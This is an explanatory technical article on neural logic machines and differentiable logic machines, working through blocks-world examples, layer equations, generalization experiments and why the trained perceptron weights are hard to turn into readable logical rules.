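# Neural logic machines and readable rules: what can be extracted, and what soft logic operators cost

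## Rules, forward chaining and what counts as a readable rule

A neural logic machine (NLM) is a neural network whose layers imitate the step-by-step application of logical rules to objects and their relations. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design and trained it on tasks such as working out family relationships, sorting arrays and rearranging stacks of blocks. Networks trained on small instances of these tasks also solved much larger ones, but any rules they had learned were encoded in numerical weights. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proposed the differentiable logic machine (DLM), which keeps the layered design but replaces the hard-to-read parts with soft versions of AND and OR. After training, a simple procedure can turn these into a written logic program.

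An engineer can try to prove that a written rule is right in every case. Dong and colleagues had no such rule, so they tested one trained network on 100,000 random block-stacking problems. They saw no failures and calculated with 99.7% confidence that the network's accuracy was at least 99.98%. That is a strong result, but it holds only for problems drawn in the same way as the sample.

### Objects, predicates and rules

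Zimmer and colleagues illustrate their method with a small scene from the blocks world, a standard test domain in AI. The scene's four objects are the floor and three blocks, u, v and w. Block u stands on v, while v and w stand on the floor.

A predicate is a property of an object, or a relation among objects, that is true or false. On(x, y) is true when x rests directly on y, and IsGround(x) is true when x is the floor. The number of arguments a predicate takes is its arity, so On has arity 2 and IsGround has arity 1. Four facts describe the whole scene:

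- On(u, v)
- On(v, floor)
- On(w, floor)
- IsGround(floor)

Anything missing from the list counts as false. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption, and it saves writing out that u is not on w, w is not on v, and so on.

The variables x and y stand for any object, whereas u, v and w name particular blocks. The quantifier ∃, "there exists", requires the statement after it to hold for at least one object in the scene, so ∃y On(x, y) means that x rests on something, which is true of the three blocks and false of the floor. The quantifier ∀, "for all", requires the statement to hold for every object. With ¬ for "not", ∀y ¬On(y, x) means that nothing rests on x.

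A rule is a statement that a conclusion holds whenever a stated combination of predicates holds. The conclusion stands to the left of an arrow and the conditions to the right, with ∧ for "and". Dong and colleagues give these two rules for the blocks world:

- Clear(x) ← ∀y ¬On(y, x)
- Moveable(x) ← ¬IsGround(x) ∧ Clear(x)

An object is clear if nothing is on it, and moveable if it is clear and is not the floor. A logic program is a set of rules that together define a target predicate.

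### Forward chaining by hand

Forward chaining repeatedly applies rules to known facts to derive new ones. In the scene above, the first round can use only the rule for Clear, because the rule for Moveable needs facts that haven't been derived yet. Checking each of the four objects gives Clear(u) and Clear(w). Block v fails because u is on it, and the floor fails because v and w are on it. The second round uses these results to apply the rule for Moveable.

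| Object | IsGround (given) | Clear (round 1) | Moveable (round 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | no | yes | yes |
| v | no | no | no |
| w | no | yes | yes |
| floor | yes | no | no |

A third round could apply rules to pairs of objects. An object is placeable, meaning a block can go on top of it, if it is clear or is the floor. Dong and colleagues then define ValidMove(x, y) ← Moveable(x) ∧ Placeable(y). Four of the twelve ordered pairs of different objects satisfy the rule: u onto w, u onto the floor, w onto u, and w onto the floor (where it already stands).

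The order of the rounds matters because the rules contain "not". Adding a fact, such as a new block on u, can invalidate earlier conclusions, here Clear(u) and Moveable(u). A reasoner that drew conclusions about Moveable before it had finished with Clear could therefore get some of them wrong.

If the question is which objects can move, Clear is an invented predicate, an intermediate predicate that the learner defines for itself. It appears in neither the given facts nor the question. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021) formally defines a program as containing an invented predicate if it uses a predicate symbol that occurs in neither the background knowledge nor the examples. A stock example, used by Zimmer and colleagues and again in *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025), defines even numbers from "zero" and "successor". The learner invents a predicate Succ2 for "two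 steps further on", and can then define a number as even if it is zero or lies two steps after an even number.

The two rules for Clear and Moveable use variables instead of block names. Each has an implicit "for all x" in front of it, so the same two rules cover a scene with four objects or with fifty-one. Applying them takes more work as the scene grows. With m objects, a predicate of arity 1 needs m checks, and a predicate of arity 2 needs m(m − 1) if its arguments must differ. For fifty blocks and a floor, that is 51 and 2,550 checks. A table of which named blocks were moveable in each known scene would not cover a new block. Dong and colleagues call rules over variables "lifted", and they hoped that a network that had learned such rules from small scenes would work unchanged on large ones.

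### Learning a program from examples

Forward chaining starts from rules, while inductive logic programming (ILP) does the reverse and learns a logic program from examples. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes three inputs: background knowledge, positive examples, which should come out true, and negative examples, which should come out false. A program is complete if, together with the background knowledge, it implies every positive example, and consistent if it implies no negative one. The learner looks for a program that is both, or one that comes close if some examples are mislabelled.

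In the blocks scene, the background knowledge is the list of four facts. The positive examples are Moveable(u) and Moveable(w), and the negative examples are Moveable(v) and Moveable(floor). The rule "x is moveable if it is not the floor" is inconsistent because it covers v, a negative example. The rule "x is moveable if it rests on something that itself rests on something" is consistent but incomplete because it covers u but not w. The pair of rules above is both consistent and complete.

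A shorter program, which drops the condition about the floor and makes every clear object moveable, does so too. As long as there is at least one block, some block stands on the floor, so the floor is not clear and the extra condition changes nothing. The two programs differ only when there are no blocks, in which case the shorter one would make the floor moveable. Even in a case this small, examples can fit more than one program, and a reader who sees the written rules can notice this at once.

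Finding a program is hard because there are so many. Cropper and Dumančić point out that the space of possible programs is infinite unless the user restricts it, for instance by limiting the form a rule can take. Even a restricted space grows exponentially with the length of the program. Cropper, Morel and Muggleton (2019), in *Learning higher-order logic programs*, derive a bound for systems that build rules from templates. A template such as P(x, y) ← Q(x, z) ∧ R(z, y) has blanks for the predicates P, Q and R. If every template has at most j conditions, it has at most j + 1 blanks, and with p predicates to choose from there are at most p^(j+1) ways to fill them. With m templates there are at most m·p^(j+1) rules, and so the number of programs with n rules is at most

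(m · p^(j+1))^n.

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with n, the number of rules in a program. Cropper and colleagues give the example of a program for decrypting text. With four templates, six predicates and two conditions per rule, there are 4 × 6³ = 864 possible rules, and therefore about 750,000 possible two-rule programs. The decryption program needs seven rules, and they put the bound on the number of programs of that length at about 10²¹.

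Each invented predicate adds to p, which enlarges the search space, but a good one can shorten the program a great deal. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) define "great-grandparent" in terms of "father" and "mother" using eight rules, one for each combination over three generations. With an invented predicate for "parent", three rules are enough. However, the learner is not told which inventions will help. Dong and colleagues hand-write a program that decides whether a block should move in order to reach a target arrangement. Eight of its nine rules define helper predicates, and the program covers only part of the task because it does not decide where the block should go.

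### Weights instead of search

Neural networks start with arbitrary numbers and adjust them until the outputs fit the examples, rather than going through programs one by one. Both the NLM and the DLM are trained this way, by gradient descent. The NLM's layers compute with perceptrons and the sigmoid, while the DLM's layers use the softmax to choose among predicates.

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce one output. In a multi-layer perceptron, the outputs of one layer of perceptrons are the inputs to the next.

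The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a common choice for the fixed function. It turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as a degree of truth. The output is 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 0 for large negative totals and 1 for large positive ones.

The softmax turns a list of scores θ₁, …, θₖ into positive weights that add up to 1, using the formula wᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / (e^(θ₁) + … + e^(θₖ)). Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the highest score gets most of the weight but not all of it.

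Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error on the examples, adjusts each weight slightly to lower the error, and repeats. The error must vary smoothly with the weights, so these networks compute with values between 0 and 1 instead of only true and false.

A single perceptron with a sigmoid can imitate the rule for Moveable. One example is σ(10·Clear(x) − 10·IsGround(x) − 5), where 1 means true and 0 means false. The output is σ(5), about 0.993, when x is clear and is not the ground, and 0.007 or less for every other combination of inputs. These weights are easy to read because a person chose them to match a rule, and nothing in gradient descent makes such round numbers more likely.

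### Four demands on a readable rule

Calling a system's rules human-readable can mean any of four things, and a system can meet one of these standards but not the next.

The weakest requirement for a readable rule is that a finite symbolic formula exists, and this is easy to meet. If a unit takes k true-or-false inputs and its output is rounded to true or false, its behaviour fits in a table of 2^k lines, which is 1,024 lines for ten inputs. Joining the "true" lines with OR gives a formula. Dong and colleagues prove a result in the other direction, from rules to networks. For any set of rules of a common type that do not refer to each other in a circle, some sufficiently large NLM carries out the forward chaining. The proof does not establish whether training produces a network whose inner values correspond to any rule a person would write.

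A more useful requirement is that someone can obtain the formula from the trained model. Dong and colleagues describe the NLM's rules as implicit in its weights and leave extracting them to future work, whereas Zimmer and colleagues provide an extraction procedure with the DLM.

The extracted rule should also be faithful, meaning that it gives the same conclusions as the model it came from. Extraction does not guarantee this. If a trained network gives one predicate a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4, a program that keeps only the heavier one is a different function and may give different answers. Measured agreement also depends on the test inputs. The long and short programs for Moveable agree on every scene with a block in it, so each would appear faithful to the other if tested only on such scenes. A faithful rule can still be incorrect, since it reproduces the model's mistakes.

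Finally, a person should be able to understand the rule and use it. Logic programs are not always easy to read. Cropper and Dumančić hold that they are, because logic resembles natural language, but their own survey contains a correct decryption program that they call long and difficult to read. It is better to test readers. Muggleton and colleagues adopt a standard that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. Michie called a learner weak if its predictions improve with more data, strong if it also produces a symbolic description of what it has learned, and ultra-strong if it can also teach the result to people, who then do better than they would from studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends this standard, and adds that different scientists may need different explanations.

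Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly, without looking at it again. In one trial they disguised the grandparent relation as a made-up chemistry problem and gave it to students who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. Of 22 students who had to work out the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7, and 5.24 once they had seen the rules that an ILP system had learned. A separate group that saw the rules without first attempting the problem averaged 4.33, so practice might explain part of the rise. The rules still helped, at least for readers with this training and a program this short.

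Names matter as well. In another trial by Muggleton and colleagues, participants who could say what a program for "ancestor" meant answered an average of 5.75 out of 7 questions correctly, compared with 3.08 for those who gave it a wrong name. It is uncertain which caused which, since understanding a program also makes it easier to name. The result is still relevant to any program extracted from a network, because its invented predicates have no meaningful names and the reader has to supply them.

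Explanations based on readable rules can make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses with explanations generated from learned rules. The explanations helped when the rules were short and easy to apply mentally. When the rules were longer or harder to apply, people who received explanations played significantly worse than people who had learned on their own.

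## How a neural logic machine applies rules with tensors

A neural logic machine (NLM) does forward chaining with tables of numbers. Each layer combines the tables it receives into new ones, using perceptrons with trained weights instead of written rules.

### Predicates as tables

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, such as a list, a grid or a stack of grids. Dong and colleagues store a predicate of arity r as a tensor with one entry for each ordered choice of r different objects. They interpret each entry, a number from 0 to 1, as the probability that the predicate is true of those objects. With m objects, the tensor has m(m − 1)…(m − r + 1) entries. In the scene with blocks u, v and w and the floor, IsGround has 4 entries, On has 12, and a predicate of arity 3 would have 24. A predicate of arity 0 has one entry and describes the whole scene, for example "every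 block is clear".

The tensor for On has a row for each x and a column for each y:

| On(x, y) | y = u | y = v | y = w | y = floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = u | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x = v | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| x = w | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| x = floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The diagonal is empty because the two objects must differ. This loses no information, because a relation between an object and itself is a property of that object and can have its own tensor of arity 1.

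The inputs can also be values between 0 and 1. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues gave each node of a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) a picture of a handwritten digit, and the task was to find the nodes next to a zero. An image-recognition network turned the pictures into such values for the NLM. Dong and colleagues trained the two networks together on graphs of 10 nodes, and the networks reached 99.4% accuracy on graphs of 50 nodes.

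### Four operations

Expansion adds a variable to a predicate, turning Moveable(x) into MoveableX(x, z), which has the same value for every z. This is necessary because the perceptrons combine only predicates over the same variables, while the rule for ValidMove has one condition on x and another on y.

Reduction removes the last variable by taking the maximum over it for "there exists" and the minimum for "for all". When the entries are 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 exactly when at least one entry is 1, and the minimum is 1 exactly when all of them are. In the table for On, the row maximum is 1 for u, v and w and 0 for the floor, which gives the predicate "x rests on something". The minimum is 0 in every row because no object rests on all the others. The layer keeps both results. Dong and colleagues' published code stores the whole grid, including the diagonal. It fills the diagonal with 0 before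 taking a maximum and with 1 before taking a minimum, so the diagonal never affects the result.

Permutation supplies all r! argument orders of a predicate of arity r, so On yields both On(x, y) and On(y, x). Reduction removes only the last variable, so a layer can compute "x rests on something" directly, but for "something rests on x" an earlier layer has to swap the arguments.

Finally, perceptrons combine the results. For each tuple of objects, such as the pair (u, v), a perceptron takes the values of all available predicates and produces one value of an invented predicate. It uses the same weights for every tuple, just as a written rule applies to every object. The number of weights therefore does not depend on the number of objects, so a network trained on four objects can run on fifty.

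Dong and colleagues allow multi-layer perceptrons here, but in their experiments they used no hidden layers and eight output predicates for each arity. Each invented predicate was one weighted sum passed through a sigmoid. A single layer of this kind can compute AND, OR and NOT, but a condition such as "exactly one of these two is true" takes two layers.

### The layer equations

Write O(i, r) for the predicates of arity r that layer i produces, with O(0, r) for the input facts. Layer i first gathers its inputs from the neighbouring arities of the layer before:

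I(i, r) = Concat( Expand(O(i−1, r−1)), O(i−1, r), Reduce(O(i−1, r+1)) )

It then computes its outputs:

O(i, r) = σ( MLP( Permute(I(i, r)); θ(i, r) ) )

Concat places the tensors side by side, MLP stands for the perceptrons, and θ(i, r) is the set of perceptron weights for layer i and arity r. The equations omit terms with an arity below 0 or above the breadth B. A network of depth D applies the two equations D times.

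Suppose each arity has eight predicates. For pairs of objects, the layer gathers 8 predicates by expansion, 8 directly and 16 by reduction, which produces two results per predicate. Permutation doubles these 32 to 64. The layer then uses eight perceptrons, each with 64 weights and a constant, for a total of 520 adjustable numbers, however many objects the scene contains.

### The blocks scene in numbers

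The following weights, chosen by hand, make a small NLM compute which objects are moveable. In layer 1, a perceptron for pairs of objects computes

Under(x, y) = σ(10·On(y, x) − 5).

This swaps the arguments of On. The entries Under(v, u), Under(floor, v) and Under(floor, w) equal σ(5), about 0.993, and the other nine equal σ(−5), about 0.007.

Layer 2 begins with reduction. The maximum of Under(x, y) over y gives HasOnTop(x), which is 0.993 for v and the floor and 0.007 for u and w. A perceptron for single objects then computes

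Moveable(x) = σ(5 − 10·HasOnTop(x) − 10·IsGround(x)).

| Object | HasOnTop | IsGround | Total before the sigmoid | Moveable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.007 | 0 | 4.93 | 0.993 |
| v | 0.993 | 0 | −4.93 | 0.007 |
| w | 0.007 | 0 | 4.93 | 0.993 |
| floor | 0.993 | 1 | −14.93 | 0.0000003 |

The results match the table worked out by hand.

Layer 2 receives only what layer 1 produces, so layer 1 has to pass on the input fact IsGround. Layer 1 could use one of its output predicates for a copy, σ(10·IsGround(x) − 5). The copy is slightly inexact, so Moveable(u) falls from 0.993 to 0.992. Dong and colleagues also offer a residual connection, which appends a layer's input predicates to its outputs unchanged. They used it in five of their thirteen tasks, including the blocks world.

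A third layer can find the valid moves. Layer 2 also computes Placeable(x) = σ(5 − 10·HasOnTop(x) + 10·IsGround(x)), which is about 0.99 for u, w and the floor and 0.007 for v. Layer 3 expands both predicates to pairs, swaps the arguments of one, and computes

ValidMove(x, y) = σ(10·Moveable(x) + 10·Placeable(y) − 15).

Of the twelve pairs, the four moves that forward chaining found score about 0.992, and the other eight score 0.007 or less. The error hardly grows from one layer to the next because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends and pushes each total back towards 0 or 1.

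### What depth and breadth allow

The proof that a large enough NLM can carry out forward chaining works by construction. Dong and colleagues give it for Horn clauses, here meaning rules with one conclusion and one or more conditions joined by "and", none of them negated. (The network itself is not limited to these, as the "not" in Moveable shows.) Take the rule

Grandparent(x, z) ← Parent(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, z).

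Expansion gives both conditions all three variables. Permutation reorders the variables so that y is last, and a perceptron computes the AND, which is true of x, z and y when y links the other two. Reduction then takes the maximum over y, because the rule only requires that at least one such person exists. If the conclusion had a variable that appeared in none of the conditions, one more expansion would add it. With Parent as an input, two layers of breadth 3 are enough.

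For a whole program, the proof orders the rules so that each uses only predicates defined by earlier rules, then builds a small NLM for each rule and stacks them. If several rules have the same conclusion, another perceptron joins them with OR. This ordering is impossible for a rule that refers to itself, such as one that defines even numbers in terms of smaller even numbers. Such a rule may need any number of rounds, but the network has a fixed number of layers.

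Depth therefore limits the number of steps in a deduction, and breadth limits how many objects the network can consider together. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023) worked out the breadth limit exactly in *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks*. Given enough layers, an NLM of breadth B can compute any logical formula with at most B variables, even one that counts ("at least three objects are such that…"), provided that reduction can sum values as well as take their maximum. There are formulas with B variables that no NLM of breadth B − 1 can compute.

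An NLM of breadth 2 cannot reliably detect triangles in a graph, for example. It gives the same answer for two separate triangles as for a single ring of six nodes, since every node in both graphs has two neighbours. Luo and colleagues trained NLMs to detect triangles in graphs of 10 nodes, using the maximum for reduction. Breadth 2 scored 51% and breadth 3 scored 100%.

Greater breadth can also reduce the number of layers needed. Consider the task of checking whether a path of at most k steps joins two given nodes. Luo and colleagues prove that with breadth 2, the number of layers must grow in proportion to k, since each layer passes information along only one more edge. With breadth 3, a layer can check whether some third node is within reach of both ends. Each such layer doubles the path length the network can detect, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of k.

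### Tests on larger instances

In five tasks published in 2019, Dong and colleagues gave the network a family tree described by the relations son, daughter, father and mother. The network had to work out who has a father, who has a sister, and who is whose grandparent, uncle or maternal great-uncle. They trained the networks on families of 20 people and tested them on families of 20 and 100.

Five more tasks used graphs, with training on graphs of 10 nodes and testing on graphs of 10 and 50. The network had to find nodes next to a red node, pairs of nodes joined by a path of at most four or at most six steps, and nodes with exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges. Of the thirteen tasks, only the one with exactly two outgoing edges used breadth 4. A natural rule for it involves four different nodes, because a must have edges to b and c but to no other node d.

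The best networks scored 100% on all ten tasks at both sizes. Some training runs fell short, and on the great-uncle task only two runs in ten met the training target.

One baseline was a memory network, which keeps facts in a list and answers a question by looking them up several times. Each object had a number as its name, and the network did poorly on larger instances. Its accuracy on "has a father" fell from 99.9% with 20 people to 59.8% with 100. On grandparents with 100 people, it scored 63.7% when true and false cases count equally, where guessing would give 50%. Its ordinary accuracy was 97.7%, but most pairs of people are not grandparent and grandchild, so a network that nearly always answers "no" would score well.

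The other baseline was differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP), introduced in Evans and Grefenstette's *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017). It generates candidate rules from templates and learns a weight for each by gradient descent, which makes it more tolerant of mislabelled examples than traditional ILP. It also scored 100% at both sizes on nine of the ten tasks. It ran out of memory on the tenth, which was to identify nodes with exactly two outgoing edges. The NLM was therefore no more accurate on those nine tasks than a method that produces readable rules, but it could handle problems too large for ∂ILP. Zimmer and colleagues had no access to the ∂ILP code and reused the figures from Dong and colleagues, so the comparison rests on one set of measurements.

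The remaining three tasks required a sequence of actions. The networks learned them by trial and error, starting with small instances and working up to ones with 12 objects. ∂ILP has no results because it could not scale to these tasks. The table gives the share of problems completed and the average number of moves in the completed ones.

| Task | NLM, size 10 | NLM, size 50 | Memory network, size 10 | Memory network, size 50 |
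|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100%, 8 moves | 100%, 45 moves | 100%, 22 moves | 90%, 987 moves |
| Path finding | 100%, 4 moves | 100%, 4 moves | 45%, 13 moves | 12%, 43 moves |
| Blocks world | 100%, 12 moves | 100%, 84 moves | 0% | 0% |

In the sorting task, the network swaps two numbers at a time. Dong and colleagues call the task easy because the input already contains the comparison of every pair, and repeatedly swapping any two numbers that are in the wrong order will eventually sort the list. The number of swaps is more impressive than the completion rate, because sorting 50 shuffled numbers takes at least about 45.5 swaps on average, so the network's 45 is about as good as possible. Their project page describes the behaviour as very similar to selection sort, a standard method that puts one number in its final place with each swap.

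The path-finding experiment tested generalization to larger graphs, but not to longer paths. The test graphs had more nodes than the training graphs, but the start and the goal were always four steps apart in testing, compared with one to five steps in training.

In the blocks world, the network compares a current arrangement with a target arrangement and moves one block at a time. With 50 blocks and a floor in each arrangement, it handles 102 objects. A simple strategy is to put every block on the floor and then build the target, which takes at most two moves per block, or 100 in all. The network averaged 84 moves, which shows that its method was reliable but not necessarily short. Dong and colleagues joined each block's values in the two arrangements by hand and added a further layer that scored every possible move, so the choice of move did not come straight from an invented predicate.

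In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation of why some planning problems suit networks of this kind. They work backwards from a goal. For example, clearing a block requires clearing the block on top of it, then freeing the hand, then lifting that upper block off. The number of conditions that must be kept true along the way stays the same however many blocks there are. For problems with this property, they prove that a network of fixed breadth can choose the moves, although its depth may have to grow with the number of objects. They expect that no network of fixed size can solve the general case of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

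The 2019 results are still evidence that a network with logical structure can generalize to larger problems. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), an overview of work that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, cites them among its encouraging examples. It also calls for research into when such structure helps.

### Representing a rule and learning it

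Training can fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. Luo and colleagues saw this when they trained NLMs to find four nodes that are all joined to one another. An NLM of breadth 4 can represent the rule, but theirs scored only 82% to 84% on graphs of the training size, and they could not explain why.

The order of training can matter too. The experiments in *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* used NLM layers to rearrange six blocks in five tasks of increasing difficulty. On the two hardest tasks, networks that reused layers from the earlier tasks converged much faster than networks trained from scratch, which sometimes failed to find the best policy.

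A perfect score in training does not show that the network has learned the intended rule. Luo and colleagues trained two versions of a breadth-3 NLM to recognize grandparents in families of 20. One version reduced by taking the maximum and the other by adding the values. Both scored 100% on families of 20. On families of 80, the maximum version still scored 100%, but the sum version fell to 35.7%.

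This can happen, for example, with the numbers from the blocks scene. Suppose two people are not grandparent and grandchild, and each possible person in between contributes a "false" value of 0.007. The maximum of these values is 0.007 whatever the size of the family, but their sum grows with each additional person. In a family of 20, the values for the 18 other people add up to 0.12, which a perceptron with a threshold of 0.5 correctly classifies as false. In a family of 80, the 78 values add up to 0.52, and the same perceptron outputs "true".

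Luo and colleagues prove that, under strict conditions, a network that is right on every possible input up to some finite size N is right on inputs of any size. The network must store numbers with limited precision and reduce by an operation such as the maximum. A given design allows only finitely many different networks of this kind, so N can be chosen large enough that every wrong network fails on at least one input of size N or smaller.

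Practical training falls far short of that condition. About 12 million different graphs have exactly 10 nodes, counting graphs that differ only in their node names as one, and N may be much larger than 10. Dong and colleagues trained on at most 100,000 random examples for each graph task. The networks' perfect scores on 50-node graphs are good evidence that they had learned something close to the right rule, but a network that fails only on rare graphs could have scored the same.

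## Why the trained weights do not read as rules

Dong and colleagues left extracting rules from a trained NLM to future work. Zimmer and colleagues go further, saying that an NLM cannot provide an interpretable solution after training because it uses perceptrons. They base this on the network's design, not on a failed attempt at extraction. Anyone trying to find out what a trained NLM learned needs to know whether "cannot" means that extraction is impossible, impractical or untried.

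Without readable rules, testing is the only evidence of the network's accuracy. The network solved 100,000 block-stacking problems without a failure, which supports an accuracy of at least 99.994% at 99.7% confidence, slightly stronger than the published conclusion. If it failed on 0.006% of such problems, the chance of seeing no failure in 100,000 would be about 0.25%. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 random instances for their other results, and a perfect score on 1,000 supports an accuracy of only about 99.4% or higher at the same confidence. Larger samples raise this lower bound, but they don't show which problems the network would get wrong.

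### Counting the weights

With eight predicates of each arity and no hidden layers, as in the published experiments, the layer equations fix how many inputs each perceptron receives in an inner layer of breadth 3:

| Arity | By expansion | Direct | By reduction | Argument orders | Inputs per perceptron | Numbers in eight perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8 | 16 | 1 | 24 | 200 |
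| 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 32 | 264 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 64 | 520 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | – | 6 | 96 | 776 |

The last column includes one constant per perceptron and adds up to 1,760. The family-tree networks had four layers of this breadth, followed by one more weighted sum that turned the last layer's predicates into an answer. Their several thousand numbers would fit on a few printed pages. Dong and colleagues argue that such small, shallow perceptrons limit the complexity of the logic and so encourage simple rules. They do limit the form of a rule, but not the number of conditions in it, and a rule with 64 conditions can be very hard to read.

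### One perceptron as a rule

A perceptron with a sigmoid outputs more than 0.5 exactly when its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold. Take σ(3a + 2b + 2c − t), where a, b and c are each 0 or 1:

| Threshold t | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | a or b or c |
| 2.5 | a or (b and c) |
| 3.5 | any two of the three |
| 4.5 | a and (b or c) |
| 5.5 | a and b and c |

The weights are the same in all five rows, so a reader cannot tell from the weight of a alone whether a is sufficient, necessary or neither. At t = 3.5, a has the largest weight but the same role in the rule as b and c. Different weights and thresholds can also give the same rule. With the weights in the table, any threshold between 3 and 4 gives "any two of the three", and so does σ(a + b + c − 1.5).

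A truth table of eight lines shows what a perceptron with three binary inputs computes, but with 64 inputs the table would need 2^64 lines, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Some input combinations can never occur. For example, a predicate that holds for all z also holds for some z (given at least one z), and this alone excludes about 99% of the lines for a perceptron over pairs. The remaining 1% is still too many lines to print.

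A formula can be much shorter than a table, but it isn't always. If all 64 weights are 1 and the threshold is 31.5, the perceptron computes "at least 32 of the 64 inputs are true". Writing this rule as an OR of ANDs takes one AND for every choice of 32 inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in total, and leaving out any one of them would make the formula wrong.

This is partly a problem of notation. The English phrase is five words long. A logic program can define the same thing with at most 2,048 helper predicates of the form "at least k of the first n inputs are true", each with at most two rules. Such a program would be correct and finite, but few people would call it readable.

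A trained perceptron may well be simpler than this worst case. If 60 of its 64 weights were exactly zero, a 16-line table would describe it completely. Small weights can still matter, though, because sixty weights of 0.1 can add up to 6 and decide the outcome.

### From one perceptron to a network

Reading each perceptron correctly is not enough to recover the rule, because the next layer receives the sigmoid's output, not a rounded "true" or "false". Suppose one perceptron computes p = σ(3a + 2b + 2c − 3.5), and a perceptron in the next layer computes q = σ(10p − 7). Read separately, p means "at least two of a, b and c are true". When p is exactly 0 or 1, q rounds to the same value, so q looks like a copy of p.

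| True inputs | p | q | Answer of the network | Answer of the separate readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.38 | 0.04 | false | false |
| b, c | 0.62 | 0.32 | false | true |
| a, b | 0.82 | 0.76 | true | true |
| a, b, c | 0.97 | 0.94 | true | true |

The network actually computes "a and (b or c)". The value of p carries to the next layer both the fact that two inputs are true and some information about which two, and rounding destroys the information about which two. In a network with several layers, this kind of error feeds into every later layer.

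How often this happens in trained NLMs depends on how close their intermediate values are to 0 or 1. Dong and colleagues usually trained on the family and graph tasks until the error fell below one millionth, which pushes the final answers very close to 0 or 1. The training does not put the same pressure on the intermediate predicates.

Those predicates also have no names. Each layer of breadth 3 creates 32 of them, and the reader has to work out what each one means from its weights on 32 other unnamed predicates in the previous layer.

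An NLM can spread a concept over several predicates. For example, one layer can compute "a or b" and "a and b", and the next can subtract the second from the first to get "exactly one of a and b". *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) compares two related networks whose hidden nodes compute AND and OR. The network built entirely from such nodes recovered the rules exactly, while the one with a weighted sum as its output layer spread them over several hidden nodes. An NLM has a weighted sum at its output and perceptrons everywhere else, so it has at least as much freedom to spread rules in this way.

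Finally, many weight settings compute the same function. The eight predicates of one arity can appear in any order. Each can also be replaced by its negation, provided that the next layer reverses the corresponding weights and swaps "for all" with "there exists". For one inner layer of breadth 3, this gives (8! × 2⁸)⁴, or about 10²⁸, equivalent settings. These symmetries prevent a reader from comparing two training runs weight by weight, though they don't make a single network harder to read. The runs may also have learned different algorithms. On the sorting task, Dong and colleagues found that some trained networks behaved like selection sort and others like bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring numbers.

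### Possible in principle, hard in the worst case

Any NLM with true-or-false inputs has an exact formula that holds for any number of objects. A first-layer perceptron with k inputs can output at most 2^k different values. Reduction takes the maximum or minimum of existing values, so it creates no new ones, however many objects there are. By the same argument, each predicate in each later layer has a finite list of possible values. A formula with quantifiers can state when each value occurs, and joining the formulas for the values that lead to "true" with "or" gives the rule.

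In the family-tree tasks, the first layer is easy to read. Each perceptron over pairs has eight inputs, the four relations in both argument orders. Two people are either not parent and child, which is one case, or one is the parent of the other, which gives eight cases (two directions, two sexes for the parent and two for the child). Only nine of the 256 input combinations can therefore occur, and a nine-line table describes each perceptron exactly, including outputs between 0 and 1. From the second layer on, the tables can grow very quickly because each perceptron combines dozens of inputs that may each have several values.

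Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, measured how hard it is to answer much more modest questions, which concern a single decision of a model with true-or-false inputs:

| Question | One perceptron | Multi-layer perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to reverse the answer? | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these given inputs guarantee the answer? | fast | coNP-complete |
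| How few inputs guarantee the answer? | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give "true"? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the computing time grows only as a power of the model's size. The other labels are classes of problems with no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Researchers also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

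The third question is easy to answer for one perceptron. Suppose the rule is 3a + 2b + 2c > 3.5, with a and b true and c false. Ranking the inputs by how strongly they support the answer puts a before b. Fixing a alone is not enough, since the total could be as low as 3. Fixing a and b guarantees a total of at least 5, so these two inputs are the shortest explanation. The method works equally well with 64 inputs, so a single decision is easy to explain even when the perceptron's complete rule would be too long to print.

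This ranking fails in a multi-layer perceptron, because an input can support the answer through one hidden perceptron and oppose it through another. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that depth makes networks harder to explain, but they proved only that networks of 36 layers are harder to explain than networks of 6, and that proof relies on a further unproved assumption and a limit on the size of the weights. The published NLMs have 3 to 8 layers.

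These results describe the worst case as networks grow, so they do not show that any particular NLM is unreadable. A network trained on a simple task may be far from the worst case. The proofs also apply only to ordinary networks whose hidden perceptrons replace negative totals with 0, not to networks with sigmoids and quantifiers. Barceló and colleagues leave questions about a model's overall behaviour to later work.

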